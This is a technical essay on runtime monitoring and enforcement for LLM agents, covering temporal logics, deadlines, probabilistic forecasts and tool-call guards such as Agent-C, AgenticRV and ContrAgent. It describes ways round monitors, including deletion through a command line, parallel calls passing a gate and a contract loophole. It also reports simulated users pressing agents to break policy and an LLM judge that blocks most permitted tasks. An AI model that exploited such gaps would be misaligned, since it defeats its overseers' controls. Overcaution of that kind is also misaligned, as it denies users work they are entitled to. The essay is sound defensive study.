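LTLf fits a run that the agent has declared finished, for example by giving its final answer. An "eventually" requirement that is still unmet at that point has been violated. *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining* (2014) gives the example of a day's transactions, where someone who asks whether a condition always held expects a yes or a no. Amjad and colleagues advise against finite-trace logics for monitoring because the system's behaviour is infinite and only the observation is finite. That is a good reason not to use LTLf while an agent is still working, but it does not apply once the agent has finished.

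The end of the run must also be the end of the period the rule covers. If the user can approve tomorrow and the agent will then resume the task in a new run, the complete trace consists of both runs. Even when F approve is false, the agent may not be at fault, since it can ask for approval but can't give it.

A run stopped by a step or token limit is harder to judge, because the agent might have met the requirement if it had continued. If the deployed agent has the same limit, the limit is part of the system under evaluation, and LTLf is appropriate. For example, an agent that had 50 steps to send a report and did not send one violated the requirement. If the evaluator set the limit only to save money, the log is a prefix of the run that the agent would otherwise have produced, so the three-valued semantics applies and an unmet "eventually" is undecided.

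A log can also be truncated, meaning that the run continued but the end of the record is missing. An unmet "eventually" is again undecided, and the three-valued semantics applies. If the evaluator knows that the run ended at some point, the monitor can consider only finite continuations, as in a business process. Unlike the steps that an artificial limit prevents, the missing steps did happen, so the evaluator may be able to settle the question from another source, such as the database's own records.

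The code that runs the agent can usually record in the final event why the agent stopped. If a log has no final event, the evaluator should assume that the log is truncated or the run is still going.

The table shows the verdicts for the log {read}{read, billing}{ask} under the three readings.

| Requirement | The agent declared itself finished | A limit stopped the agent | The log is truncated |
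|---|---|---|---|
| ¬delete U approve | false | false with the limit, ? without it | ? |
| ¬delete W approve | true | true with the limit, ? without it | ? |
| F report | false | false with the limit, ? without it | ? |
| G ¬delete | true | true with the limit, ? without it | ? |
| F ask | true | true | true |
| G ¬billing | false | false | false |

The last two verdicts don't depend on why the log ends, because the log is a good prefix for F ask and a bad prefix for G ¬billing.

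The choice of reading can change an evaluation considerably. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 100 tasks. In 20 of them, the agent reaches the step limit without sending a report or deleting anything. Of the 80 runs that finish, the agent sends a report in 70 and deletes something in 5.

| How the evaluator treats the 20 stopped runs | Runs that satisfy F report | Runs that satisfy G ¬delete |
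|---|---|---|
| as complete (LTLf) | 70% | 95% |
| leaves them out | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| as undecided | between 70% and 90% | between 75% and 95% |

Treating the stopped runs as complete gives the lowest possible score for F report and the highest possible score for G ¬delete, because a stopped agent can no longer send a report or delete anything.

For the same reason, if an evaluator cuts the same runs off earlier and applies LTLf, the score for a prefix-closed rule such as G ¬delete or ¬delete W approve cannot fall, and the score for F report or ¬delete U approve cannot rise. An agent can therefore appear to follow its prohibitions better just because the evaluator gave it fewer steps.

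## Can a deadline or a forecast make up for the missing future?

While the database agent waits, a monitor can't report that approval will never come, since it might come at the next step. It can report that no approval came in the first 20 steps, or that approval now looks unlikely. An operator can act on either report, but neither proves a violation of the original requirement.

### Until with a limit

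The bounded until p U≤k q means that q happens at most k steps from now and that p holds at every step before it. A recursion on k defines it:

p U≤0 q = q

p U≤k q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U≤(k−1) q)), for k ≥ 1.

This is the law for strong until, with a limit that falls by one at each step. When the limit reaches 0, the formula reduces to q, which the monitor can decide at the current step.

Suppose that p and q are single propositions. Then p U≤k q holds if q holds at one of the first k + 1 steps of a trace and p holds at every step before that one. The first k + 1 steps therefore decide the formula, so every prefix of that length is good or bad. A trace that violates the formula has a bad prefix and a trace that satisfies it has a good one, so bounded until is both a safety and a co-safety property. A monitor reaches a verdict after at most k + 1 observations.

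For ¬delete U≤3 approve, the monitor works like this:

| Step | Formula to check | Approval | Deletion without approval | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬delete U≤3 approve | true | false | ? |
| 2 | ¬delete U≤2 approve | true | false | ? |
| 3 | ¬delete U≤1 approve | true | false | ? |
| 4 | approve | true | false | false |

The run {read}{read}{ask}{approve} gets "?" three times and then true. If the agent reads another table at step 4 instead, the last verdict is false. The monitor needs k + 3 states, six in this case, because it has to track how much of the limit is left.

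In the six-step run introduced at the beginning, the user approves at step 5. The bounded rule with k = 3 is already false at step 4, although the agent did nothing wrong and the approval comes one step later. A larger k would accept this run, but for every k there is a run in which the approval comes one step too late.

The deadline changes only the liveness part of the rule:

p U≤k q = (p W q) ∧ F≤k q.

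A deadline leaves the safety part p W q unchanged and replaces "q eventually" with "q within k steps". A verdict of true for the bounded rule therefore also holds for the ordinary until, as does a verdict of false caused by an unapproved deletion. If the verdict is false only because the limit ran out, the ordinary until is still undecided. A monitor should record the cause of a false verdict, because an operator would respond very differently to an unapproved deletion than to a slow user.

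### Answering every request in time

The limit above starts when the run does, before the agent has asked for anything. Starting it at the request usually makes more sense. The bounded response property G(r → F≤k a) requires an answer within k steps of every request.

A response property with a deadline of k steps is a safety property. If a trace violates it, some request at step i has no answer from step i to step i + k. The first i + k steps form a bad prefix, because no later answer can be on time. The monitor can never confirm the property, since the next request may go unanswered for too long. With the deadline, the monitor can at least detect a violation of the hospital rule, whereas it can never reach a verdict on the unbounded response property.

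*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system for household agents and self-driving cars, checks such rules with a countdown. The monitor is idle until an unanswered request arrives, then counts down, and returns to idle if an answer comes in time. One counter is enough for any number of open requests, because the oldest has the earliest deadline and a single answer satisfies them all. To check that each request gets its own answer, an engineer has to put identifiers in the log.

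The countdown as they define it allows one step too many. It starts at k on the step of the request, reaches 0 after k more steps without an answer, and still accepts an answer on the next step. Starting at k − 1 corrects this for any k of at least 1. In their rule that a car must start moving within 100 control cycles of a green light, the error adds a tenth of a second to a ten-second limit. In their emergency stop rule, it extends the limit from 2 cycles to 3.

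### Choosing the deadline

Suppose users always approve eventually, and the time they take is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes. The probability that an approval takes longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/10). A 30-minute limit flags e^(−3), or about 5%, of the requests that users would have approved, and a 60-minute limit flags e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

The longer limit looks much better until some requests really do go unanswered, because the operator then hears about them half an hour later. Suppose that users never answer 10 requests out of 1,000 and answer the rest as before:

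| Limit | Alarms for requests that never get an answer | Alarms for late answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | about 49 | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 10 | about 2.5 | 80% |

Whether 30 or 60 minutes is right depends on how much harm a late alarm does, which the formula leaves out. The exponential distribution also makes it easier to choose a limit. If users who have gone home answer the next morning, a 60-minute limit flags all of their requests, and a limit long enough to avoid this is too long to be useful during the day.

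### Steps and minutes

A limit in steps is a poor substitute for one in minutes when an agent has to wait for a person. If the agent asks a question and then does nothing, the log may get no new entries, in which case a limit of 20 steps never runs out. An agent that keeps reading tables while it waits could use up those 20 steps in a minute.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, and each event in the trace carries a timestamp. For example, G(ask → F[0,30] approve) requires an approval within 30 minutes of each question. Bollig uses a similar logic but requires the first approval to fall within the interval, whereas the more common definition accepts any approval in it. The two definitions give the same result for intervals that start at 0. If approvals come after 3 and 7 minutes, however, F[5,10] approve is true under the common definition and false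 under Bollig's.

Even with timestamps, a monitor that runs only when an event arrives can't detect that a deadline has passed until the next event. Bollig gives the example of a system that produces an event before time 1 if an error occurs, and otherwise produces nothing until after time 100. If no event has arrived by time 1, there was no error, but the monitor needs a timer to reach that conclusion before the next event.

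Checking for an exact time also takes more memory than checking for a time limit. A monitor can check that every request is answered within 10 minutes by storing only the oldest open request. To check that an answer comes exactly 10 minutes after each request, it has to store every request from the last 10 minutes, and there may be any number of them.

Sometimes the system already has a deadline. If the code around an agent ends every run after 50 logged steps, replacing F report with F≤49 report doesn't change the verdict on any completed run. The engineer must check that both limits count the same thing. If the code counts 50 tool calls but the log also contains messages, a report can arrive after step 50 of the log and still meet the code's deadline.

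### Ruling out impossible futures

A deadline changes the requirement. A monitor can instead keep the requirement and use a model of the system to rule out some continuations. Let M be the set of traces that the model allows. The monitor gives the usual three-valued verdicts, but considers only continuations that stay in M.

For example, suppose the code around the database agent accepts no approvals after the user logs out, and the deletion tool doesn't work without an approval. After {read}{ask}{logout}, an ordinary monitor outputs "?" for both ¬delete U approve and ¬delete W approve. A monitor with a model of this code outputs false for the strong rule, because no approval can come, and true for the weak one, because no deletion can come either. The model covers only a few lines of conventional code, so the monitor doesn't have to predict what a language model will do.

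Now suppose that an administrator can approve deletions through a separate page, which the engineer forgot to include in the model. The monitor reports at step 3 that the strong rule is false, and at step 4 an approval arrives. No trace in M begins with this prefix, and any claim about every member of an empty set holds, so the definition gives both true and false. A monitor needs another output for this case. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) notes that a verdict of true or false can turn into this extra verdict when the run departs from the assumptions, so definite verdicts are permanent only as long as the model holds.

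A model that allows continuations the real system can't produce keeps some verdicts at "?" longer than necessary, but every definite verdict is correct. Leaving out continuations that can happen is worse, because a definite verdict may then be wrong, and the monitor can detect the problem only if the run later does something the model excludes.

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, build a monitor with a separate output, "rej", for runs that leave the model. Their example is a rover that inspects radiation levels in a simulated nuclear store. The rover visits a series of waypoints, but must abort the mission and return to the entrance after an orange or red reading. Immediately after such a reading, the monitor reports that "the mission is eventually completed" is false. If any waypoints are left, it also reports that the rover won't visit all five. An operator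 could plan another inspection while the rover is on its way back.

They also monitor the response property "every orange or red reading leads to an abort", and say its verdict becomes true after a red reading. By their own definition, the verdict should be true before the first event if the model always aborts after such readings. A model can therefore make it possible to reach a verdict on a response property that an ordinary monitor could never decide, but that verdict adds nothing to what the model already guaranteed. Monitoring provides new information about the actual rover only by checking whether the rover follows the model.

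### Forecasts from past behaviour

Nobody has a complete model of how a language model will behave, but an engineer can collect earlier runs and extrapolate from them. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* extrapolates from the current trace alone. Its example is the rule that every request eventually gets a grant, with these two traces of seven steps:

| Trace | Requests at steps | Grants at steps | Prediction |
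|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4 | 3 | presumably false |
| Second | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6 | presumably true |

For each open request, the method compares the shortest wait still possible with the longest wait that ended in a grant. In both traces, the longest successful wait is 2 steps. In the first trace, the request at step 4 can't get a grant before step 8, a wait of 4 steps, so the prediction is negative. In the second, the last request could still get a grant after 1 step.

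The method outputs one of five verdicts rather than a probability, and it has no basis for a prediction until at least one request has succeeded. One very slow grant lengthens the wait that counts as normal for every later request in the trace. The verdict also depends on how the engineer writes the formula. On one trace, the verdict is "presumably false" for GF(r ∨ g) and "presumably true" for GF r ∨ GF g, although the two formulas are equivalent.

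ProbGuard estimates probabilities from recorded runs. An expert chooses the propositions that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of their truth values is a state. The program counts the transitions between states and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. In one household task, the agent went from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 transitions, or 16.85%.

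While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so with θ = 0.9 it intervenes at 0.86. To handle deadlines, Wang and colleagues combine the chain with the countdown described above, so that the state includes the time left and a missed deadline counts as unsafe.

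They tested the driving version in seven simulated scenarios that led to traffic violations or collisions, using Apollo, driving software that doesn't include a language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead with θ = 0.7. At that setting, however, it also raised an alarm in 100% of the safe scenarios. It did so in 75% of them at θ = 0.5 and in none at θ = 0.3. At θ = 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second ahead. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds per check, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead would come too late.

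The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the predicted probability of safety fell below θ, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
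| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning at 0.9 does better than stopping at 0.5 on both measures. Stopping at 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mostly because it also keeps the agent from doing its task.

These results show that the forecasts are useful in the tested tasks, but not that the probabilities are accurate. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. By their own analysis, keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. The household tasks, where they wanted a stronger guarantee, would take between 530 and about 100,000. Collision probabilities are well calibrated if collisions happen about as often as predicted. Wang and colleagues say theirs are, but they support this with two estimates that differ in the expected direction, 47.15% with no other road user ahead and 56.78% with one.

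With so little data, the estimated risk also depends on how the program counts transitions that haven't been observed. For the household tasks, it adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If the agent has left a state 10 times, never to the unsafe state, and four transitions are possible, the estimated risk is 1/14, or about 7%. For driving, Wang and colleagues use the raw frequencies, which would make the same risk 0.

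More runs would not fix a poor choice of states. Suppose an agent becomes careless after a user tells it to hurry. If no proposition records that message, the chain puts hurried and unhurried agents in the same state and assigns both the same risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover this.

### Why a probability is not a verdict

A verdict of false means that no continuation can satisfy the requirement. One trace is enough to establish it, and it holds for any agent. A probability of 0.86 is a claim about many runs from the same state, so it may be right even if this run turns out to be unsafe, and testing it requires many runs that received similar estimates. The estimate also depends on the agent that produced the data. A new version of the underlying language model can make it obsolete, while the set of bad prefixes for ¬delete U approve stays the same.

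The alarms therefore mean different things. When a forecast falls below the threshold, the agent may not have broken any rule, and in ProbGuard's safe driving scenarios it never did. A low forecast may justify slowing a car down, but it doesn't justify recording a violation.

Forecasts also tend to need a deadline. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unsafe at each step, independently of earlier steps, it stays safe for 100 steps with probability 90% and for 1,000 steps with probability 37%. The probability that it stays safe forever is 0. Unless the run ends or reaches a state from which nothing can go wrong, that probability is the same for careful and careless agents, so distinguishing them requires a forecast for a limited number of steps.

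*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes a monitor for properties on which three-valued monitors stay inconclusive forever. It outputs a prediction with a confidence score, and guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without bound. This improves on a monitor that outputs "?" at every step, but the guarantee is itself a liveness property, and a finite series of predictions can't show that the prediction has changed for the last time.

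### Measuring instead of judging

For the hospital rule, a monitor could report the longest response time so far. Boker and colleagues extend safety and liveness to such quantitative properties, which assign each trace a value instead of true or false. Suppose the agent has answered three alarms after 2, 5 and 3 minutes. The longest response time of the whole run is at least 5 minutes, whatever happens next. If a fourth alarm has been waiting for 8 minutes, the longest response time is at least 8 minutes.

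This number can only go up. Any claim that the maximum is below it is false, but we can never conclude from it that the maximum won't rise. Unlike the three-valued verdict, it soon differs between an agent that answers every alarm within 5 minutes and one that ignores them all.

The longest response time is at most k exactly when the bounded response property with limit k holds. Reporting the maximum is therefore like monitoring every possible deadline at once, and the hospital can choose its deadline after seeing the data. But the maximum still can't recover the original requirement that every alarm eventually gets an answer. Suppose an agent answers the first alarm after 1 minute, the second after 2, and so on. It answers every alarm, but the maximum grows forever, as it also does when an alarm never gets an answer.

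*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) defines the shortest response time so far, which starts at infinity and never rises. The long-run average response time is much harder to monitor, because no finite prefix limits it. Even if responses to the first million alarms average 1 minute, the infinitely many still to come could bring the long-run average to any value.

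Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL) for cars and robots, whose logs contain speeds and distances. STL formulas compare measurements with limits over periods of time. Each formula has a robustness, a number that measures how far the signal is from breaking or meeting the requirement and is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. While the signal is incomplete, *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives an interval that contains every value the robustness could still take.

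Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead for 30 seconds, and its sensor measures distances from 0 to 200 metres. The robustness is the smallest distance during those 30 seconds, minus 10. If the smallest distance in the first 20 seconds is 14 metres, the final robustness can't be above 4, but it could fall to −10. The interval is [−10, 4], so the verdict is still open. If the distance drops to 8 metres at second 22, the interval becomes [−10, −2], and the requirement is definitely broken. If the distance never drops below 14 metres, the interval shrinks to the single value 4 after 30 seconds.

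If the upper bound on robustness is exactly 0, no continuation can bring the robustness above 0, but a robustness of 0 does not by itself determine whether the formula is true. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives an example in which the upper bound for a requirement on a vehicle's speed is 0 at time 20.

An operator can see from the upper end of the interval that the margin is shrinking, which a plain "?" doesn't show. But the upper end doesn't measure risk, because a car 14 metres behind a truck and closing fast has the same margin as one following steadily at 14 metres. Wang and colleagues add that margins in metres and in kilometres per hour have no common scale, so a threshold that gives good warnings for one rule may give none for another.

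## Which requirements can a monitor enforce?

A monitor that reads each tool call before the tool runs can prevent some violations as well as report them. If the database agent calls the deletion tool without an approval, the monitor can refuse the call. But it can't make the user approve a deletion, so it can enforce only the safety part of "no deletion until approval", which forbids deleting before approval, and not the liveness part, which requires that approval eventually be given.

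### Stopping the run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it might have done instead. Runs may be finite or infinite. Schneider derives three conditions that a requirement must meet before such a monitor can enforce it:

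1. Whether a run meets the requirement depends on that run alone, because the monitor observes no others.
2. If a finite run violates the requirement, so does every longer run that begins with it. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. If an infinite run violates the requirement, some finite prefix of it already does. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to intervene.

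Together, these conditions imply that the requirement is a safety property. Basin (2012) gives the example of access rules that depend on earlier actions, and the weak rule ¬delete W approve is one such rule. To enforce it, the monitor terminates the agent just before the first unapproved deletion, so the shortened run satisfies the rule.

The strong rule ¬delete U approve fails the second condition because {read}{approve} satisfies the rule but its prefix {read} violates it. The rule requires an approval, so terminating the agent at any point before one leaves a violation, even if the run is empty.

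Schneider's example is a service provider whose customer has paid. A monitor can enforce the rule that the provider does nothing except serve that customer, by terminating the provider if it tries anything else. But a provider that stops after taking the money hasn't broken this rule. The stronger rule, that every paying customer gets the service, is not a safety property, and no monitor of this type can enforce it.

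A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the hospital requires an alert within 60 seconds of each alarm. Time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the agent, so termination can't prevent a missed deadline. If the limit is ten steps instead, the monitor can terminate the agent before the tenth step. Schneider counts this as enforcement because the run never exceeds its limit, but the alert is still missing, so the run violates the requirement under LTLf and the patient is no better off.

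Most guards for LLM agents refuse a call and return an error message, and the agent can then try something else. Schneider argues that a monitor that can either refuse calls or terminate the agent can't enforce any more requirements than one that can only terminate it. Both kinds of monitor have to cover every way of performing the forbidden action. For example, an agent with access to a command line could delete a table without calling the deletion tool.

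### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. In the paper, enforcement must be sound, meaning that the resulting run always satisfies the property. It must also be transparent, meaning that a run that already satisfies the property passes through unchanged, which rules out a monitor that blocks everything.

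Suppose an agent that takes any action must eventually write an audit entry. This requirement is not a safety property, because the run {read} violates it and a later entry repairs the violation. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each action while reporting success to the agent. When the agent writes the audit entry, the automaton releases all the actions in their original order. If the agent never writes the entry, no action takes effect outside the monitor, and the empty run satisfies the requirement.

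This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Edit automata can enforce every such property, provided that the empty run satisfies it and a program can decide whether any given finite run does. The only other properties they can enforce involve a special case, in which the run so far has just one valid continuation and the automaton can produce it by itself.

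The table applies these results to several requirements, using LTLf for finite runs and assuming that each step contains one action.

| Requirement | Enforceable by stopping the run | Enforceable by an edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| ¬delete W approve | yes | yes |
| An agent that does anything eventually writes an audit entry | no | yes |
| G(search → F cite) | no | yes |
| Every opened file is eventually closed, with at least two files | no | no |
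| The run eventually ends | no | no |
| ¬delete U approve | no | no |

The citation rule is a renewal property because an infinite run satisfies it exactly when there are infinitely many moments at which no search is waiting for a citation. With two files, however, an agent can always open one before closing the other. Every file gets closed, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the automaton would hold back the agent's actions forever. Ligatti and colleagues use a similar example with resources that a program acquires and releases.

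A monitor can't transparently enforce "the run eventually ends" either, but for a different reason. Every finite run satisfies this requirement, so an endless run violates it despite having infinitely many prefixes that satisfy it. Code that stops every agent after 50 calls guarantees an end, but it isn't transparent because it also cuts off an agent that would have finished at call 60.

Some of these positive results don't apply to real agents. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. LLM agents often have this problem, because the model usually reads the result of one call before choosing the next. For example, if a monitor held back a search until the agent cited a source, the agent would have no search results to cite. Holding actions back is more practical for changes to a database, which can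 store them in a transaction and commit or discard them later.

Edit automata cannot enforce ¬delete U approve because the empty run, in which the agent does nothing, violates it and gives the automaton nothing to react to. If the agent does act, an automaton could satisfy the rule by inserting the approval itself, but a properly designed system prevents such forgery. The monitor can hold a deletion until the user approves it, as many confirmation dialogs do, but it cannot make the user approve.

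### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which enforces rules on the order of tool calls while the language model is generating the calls. Its rule language includes the predicate Before, which requires an earlier call, as in "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer", and the predicate After, which requires a later one, as in "after opening a file, the agent must close it".

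The rules can also refer to data. In one test, a user asks to return a camera, and the agent tries to read the order without identifying the user. The rule demands an earlier successful identification of the user who owns that particular order. For each proposed call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
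2. Agent-C looks up any data that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether some finite continuation satisfies all the rules.
4. If there is one, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model reads before its next attempt.

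With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the generated text. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities that this requires, so for their models Agent-C repeats the whole prompt.

When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases leaves the rules satisfiable, and that every run ending with the "safe" marker complies with the rules. They don't prove that a run will reach this marker. Checking each call is enough to enforce Before, because it is a safety requirement. Agent-C can detect that the agent has failed to meet After, which is a liveness requirement, but can't make the agent close the file.

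They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The baselines were AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules with triggers and conditions, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that follow the policy and complete the task. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, they report these figures:

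| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Conformance of 100% is close to what the proofs imply, provided the formal rules capture the written policy. Utility is more informative because nothing guarantees it. AgentSpec has slightly higher utility on the airline tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised utility from 76.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. In 17 further retail tasks, where a simulated user tried to get the agent to break the policy, the same model did the intended harm in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

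### Attempts and completed effects

After a monitor refuses a call, someone has to decide whether the call belongs in the trace. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a system that connects different monitors to the same agent and keeps attempts separate from completed effects. Suppose the database agent attempts a deletion, receives a refusal, asks the user and then tries again:

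| Event | Verdict for ¬delete W approve on all attempts | Completed effects afterwards | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | ? | read | allow |
| delete | false | read | block |
| ask | false | read, ask | allow |
| approve | false | read, ask, approve | – |
| delete | false | read, ask, approve, delete | allow |

The first attempt to delete is a bad prefix, so the verdict on the attempts stays false forever. A gate that relied on this verdict would block every later action, including the approved deletion. Resetting the monitor after each refusal could erase the record that a user withdrew an approval. A gate should instead check whether the completed effects plus the pending one satisfy the rule. A separate monitor can record the refused attempt for an audit.

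Ferrando proves that the completed effects always satisfy a given safety property under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point where the system can hold it.
- The system checks and releases effects one at a time.
- A mandatory gate rejects every effect that would violate the property.
- The system releases nothing if the gate rejects an effect or fails to answer.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence satisfies the property, a blocked effect leaves the sequence unchanged, and a released effect has passed the check. If its observations don't show whether an effect is safe, the gate can still meet the third condition by rejecting the effect, but it may then block safe effects too.

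The second condition is easy to break in an agent that makes parallel calls. Suppose each approval covers a single deletion. If two deletion calls arrive together and the gate checks both before either finishes, it treats each as the first and allows both.

In Ferrando's main experiment, scripts made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, in a simulated response to a computer incident. One monitor checked the order and age of approvals, and the other checked where reports were going and what they contained. With either monitor alone, two unsafe requests got through. Together, the monitors blocked all six without blocking any safe request. No language model chose the actions, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how well it protects a real agent. Ferrando also ran each of four scenarios once with a small language model, and presents them only as illustrations.

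### Shields and games against the environment

AgenticRV's gate can always refuse a call, but a monitor can't protect a car that is already too close to a wall, because every available action, including doing nothing, leads to a crash. The monitor has to intervene while a safe action still exists, which requires a model of what may happen next. Ferrando's proof doesn't use such a model.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training or use. An engineer can build a shield by modeling the task as a game. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment can respond in any way the model allows.

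For a safety property, an algorithm starts with all states that don't yet violate the property. It removes each state where every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it inside the set whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only such actions.

For a requirement to reach a goal, the algorithm works backwards:

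W₀ = the goal states

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ together with every state where some action leads into Wᵢ under every possible response.

If a state first appears in Wᵢ, the agent can reach the goal from it in at most i rounds. The number i is the kind of decreasing quantity that liveness proofs require.

Suppose the database agent's goal is to get an approval. While waiting, the agent can ask or read, and the user can approve or stay silent. If the model allows the user to stay silent forever, none of the sets contains the waiting state, and no shield can guarantee an approval.

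Suppose instead that, in the model, users always approve by the third question. The state with one question left is then in W₁, because asking is certain to succeed. The state with two left is in W₂, and the state with three left is in W₃. If the model is right, an agent that asks up to three times is certain to get an approval.

But an agent that only reads tables stays in the state with three questions left. It could still reach the goal from there, but it never does. A shield for liveness therefore has to force progress at some point, for example by allowing at most ten reads before the next question, whereas a shield for safety only has to keep the agent out of bad states.

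An engineer can write such a model for a simulated car or a simple game. For an agent that deals with people, the model has to include an assumption about what they will do, and the guarantee fails if a real user ignores the third question.

### Dividing until between the agent and its environment

The strong rule ¬delete U approve follows from three simpler requirements:

- ¬delete W approve, which the gate enforces;
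- F ask, which is up to the agent;
- G(ask → F approve), which is up to the user.

If the agent asks for approval at some step and the user approves every request, then an approval eventually comes. Together with the weak rule, this implies the strong rule. The code around the agent could send the request itself, so only the third requirement, that the user approves every request, has to remain an assumption about a person. This assumption is odd because asking for approval makes sense only if the user can refuse. If the user refuses and never approves, ¬delete U approve is false even though everyone has behaved properly.

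Contracts record such a division of responsibility between an agent and its environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system in which a contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. Tool calls belong to the agent, while user messages, tool results and permissions belong to the environment. If the assumption fails, the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee.

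One of their examples requires an approval to occur and forbids refunds before it, with no assumption. If no approval ever comes, the agent has violated the contract. Adding the assumption F approve avoids this but creates a loophole. Suppose an agent deletes something at step 1 and the user never approves anything. Under Xiao and colleagues' definitions, the online monitor blocks the deletion because an approval could still come. But when the same monitor evaluates a completed log of such a run, the assumption is false, so the agent satisfies the contract despite the deletion.

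Separate contracts avoid the problem:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| none | ¬delete W approve | The agent never deletes anything before an approval, whatever the user does. |
| none | F ask | The agent asks for approval. |
| F approve | F delete | If the user approves, the agent carries out the deletion. |

Without the contract for F ask, an agent could avoid all work by never asking, since the assumption F approve would then normally fail.

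To prepare the contracts, a language model translates written requirements into formulas, and a person reviews an English translation of the formulas. During the run, ContrAgent checks each tool call before it executes. If the call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or refers the decision to a person. The agent receives a message with the reason for the refusal and, where possible, the action it must take first.

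ContrAgent can reject every call except the one a contract requires next, but the agent can still end the session without making that call. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligation. If the agent doesn't act on the reminder, the contract fails.

### Agents that break no rule and finish nothing

Blocking can produce an agent that obeys every prohibition and gets nothing done. Schneider noted that a monitor enforces a rule if it enforces any stricter one, and that the strictest rule allows no runs.

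Xiao and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service. They ran 40 tasks per area with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They defined success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that the setup blocked.

| Setup | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
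|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second language model shows how serious the objection is, because it matched ContrAgent's safety but the agent completed fewer than a quarter of the permitted tasks. ContrAgent's result suggests that precise rules can avoid this loss, at least where the procedures are explicit. ContrAgent's three developers made these measurements themselves, and two of them work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is derived from. The developers also wrote the contracts from the same procedures that define the benchmark's forbidden tasks, so the safety score provides little evidence about harms that no procedure mentions.

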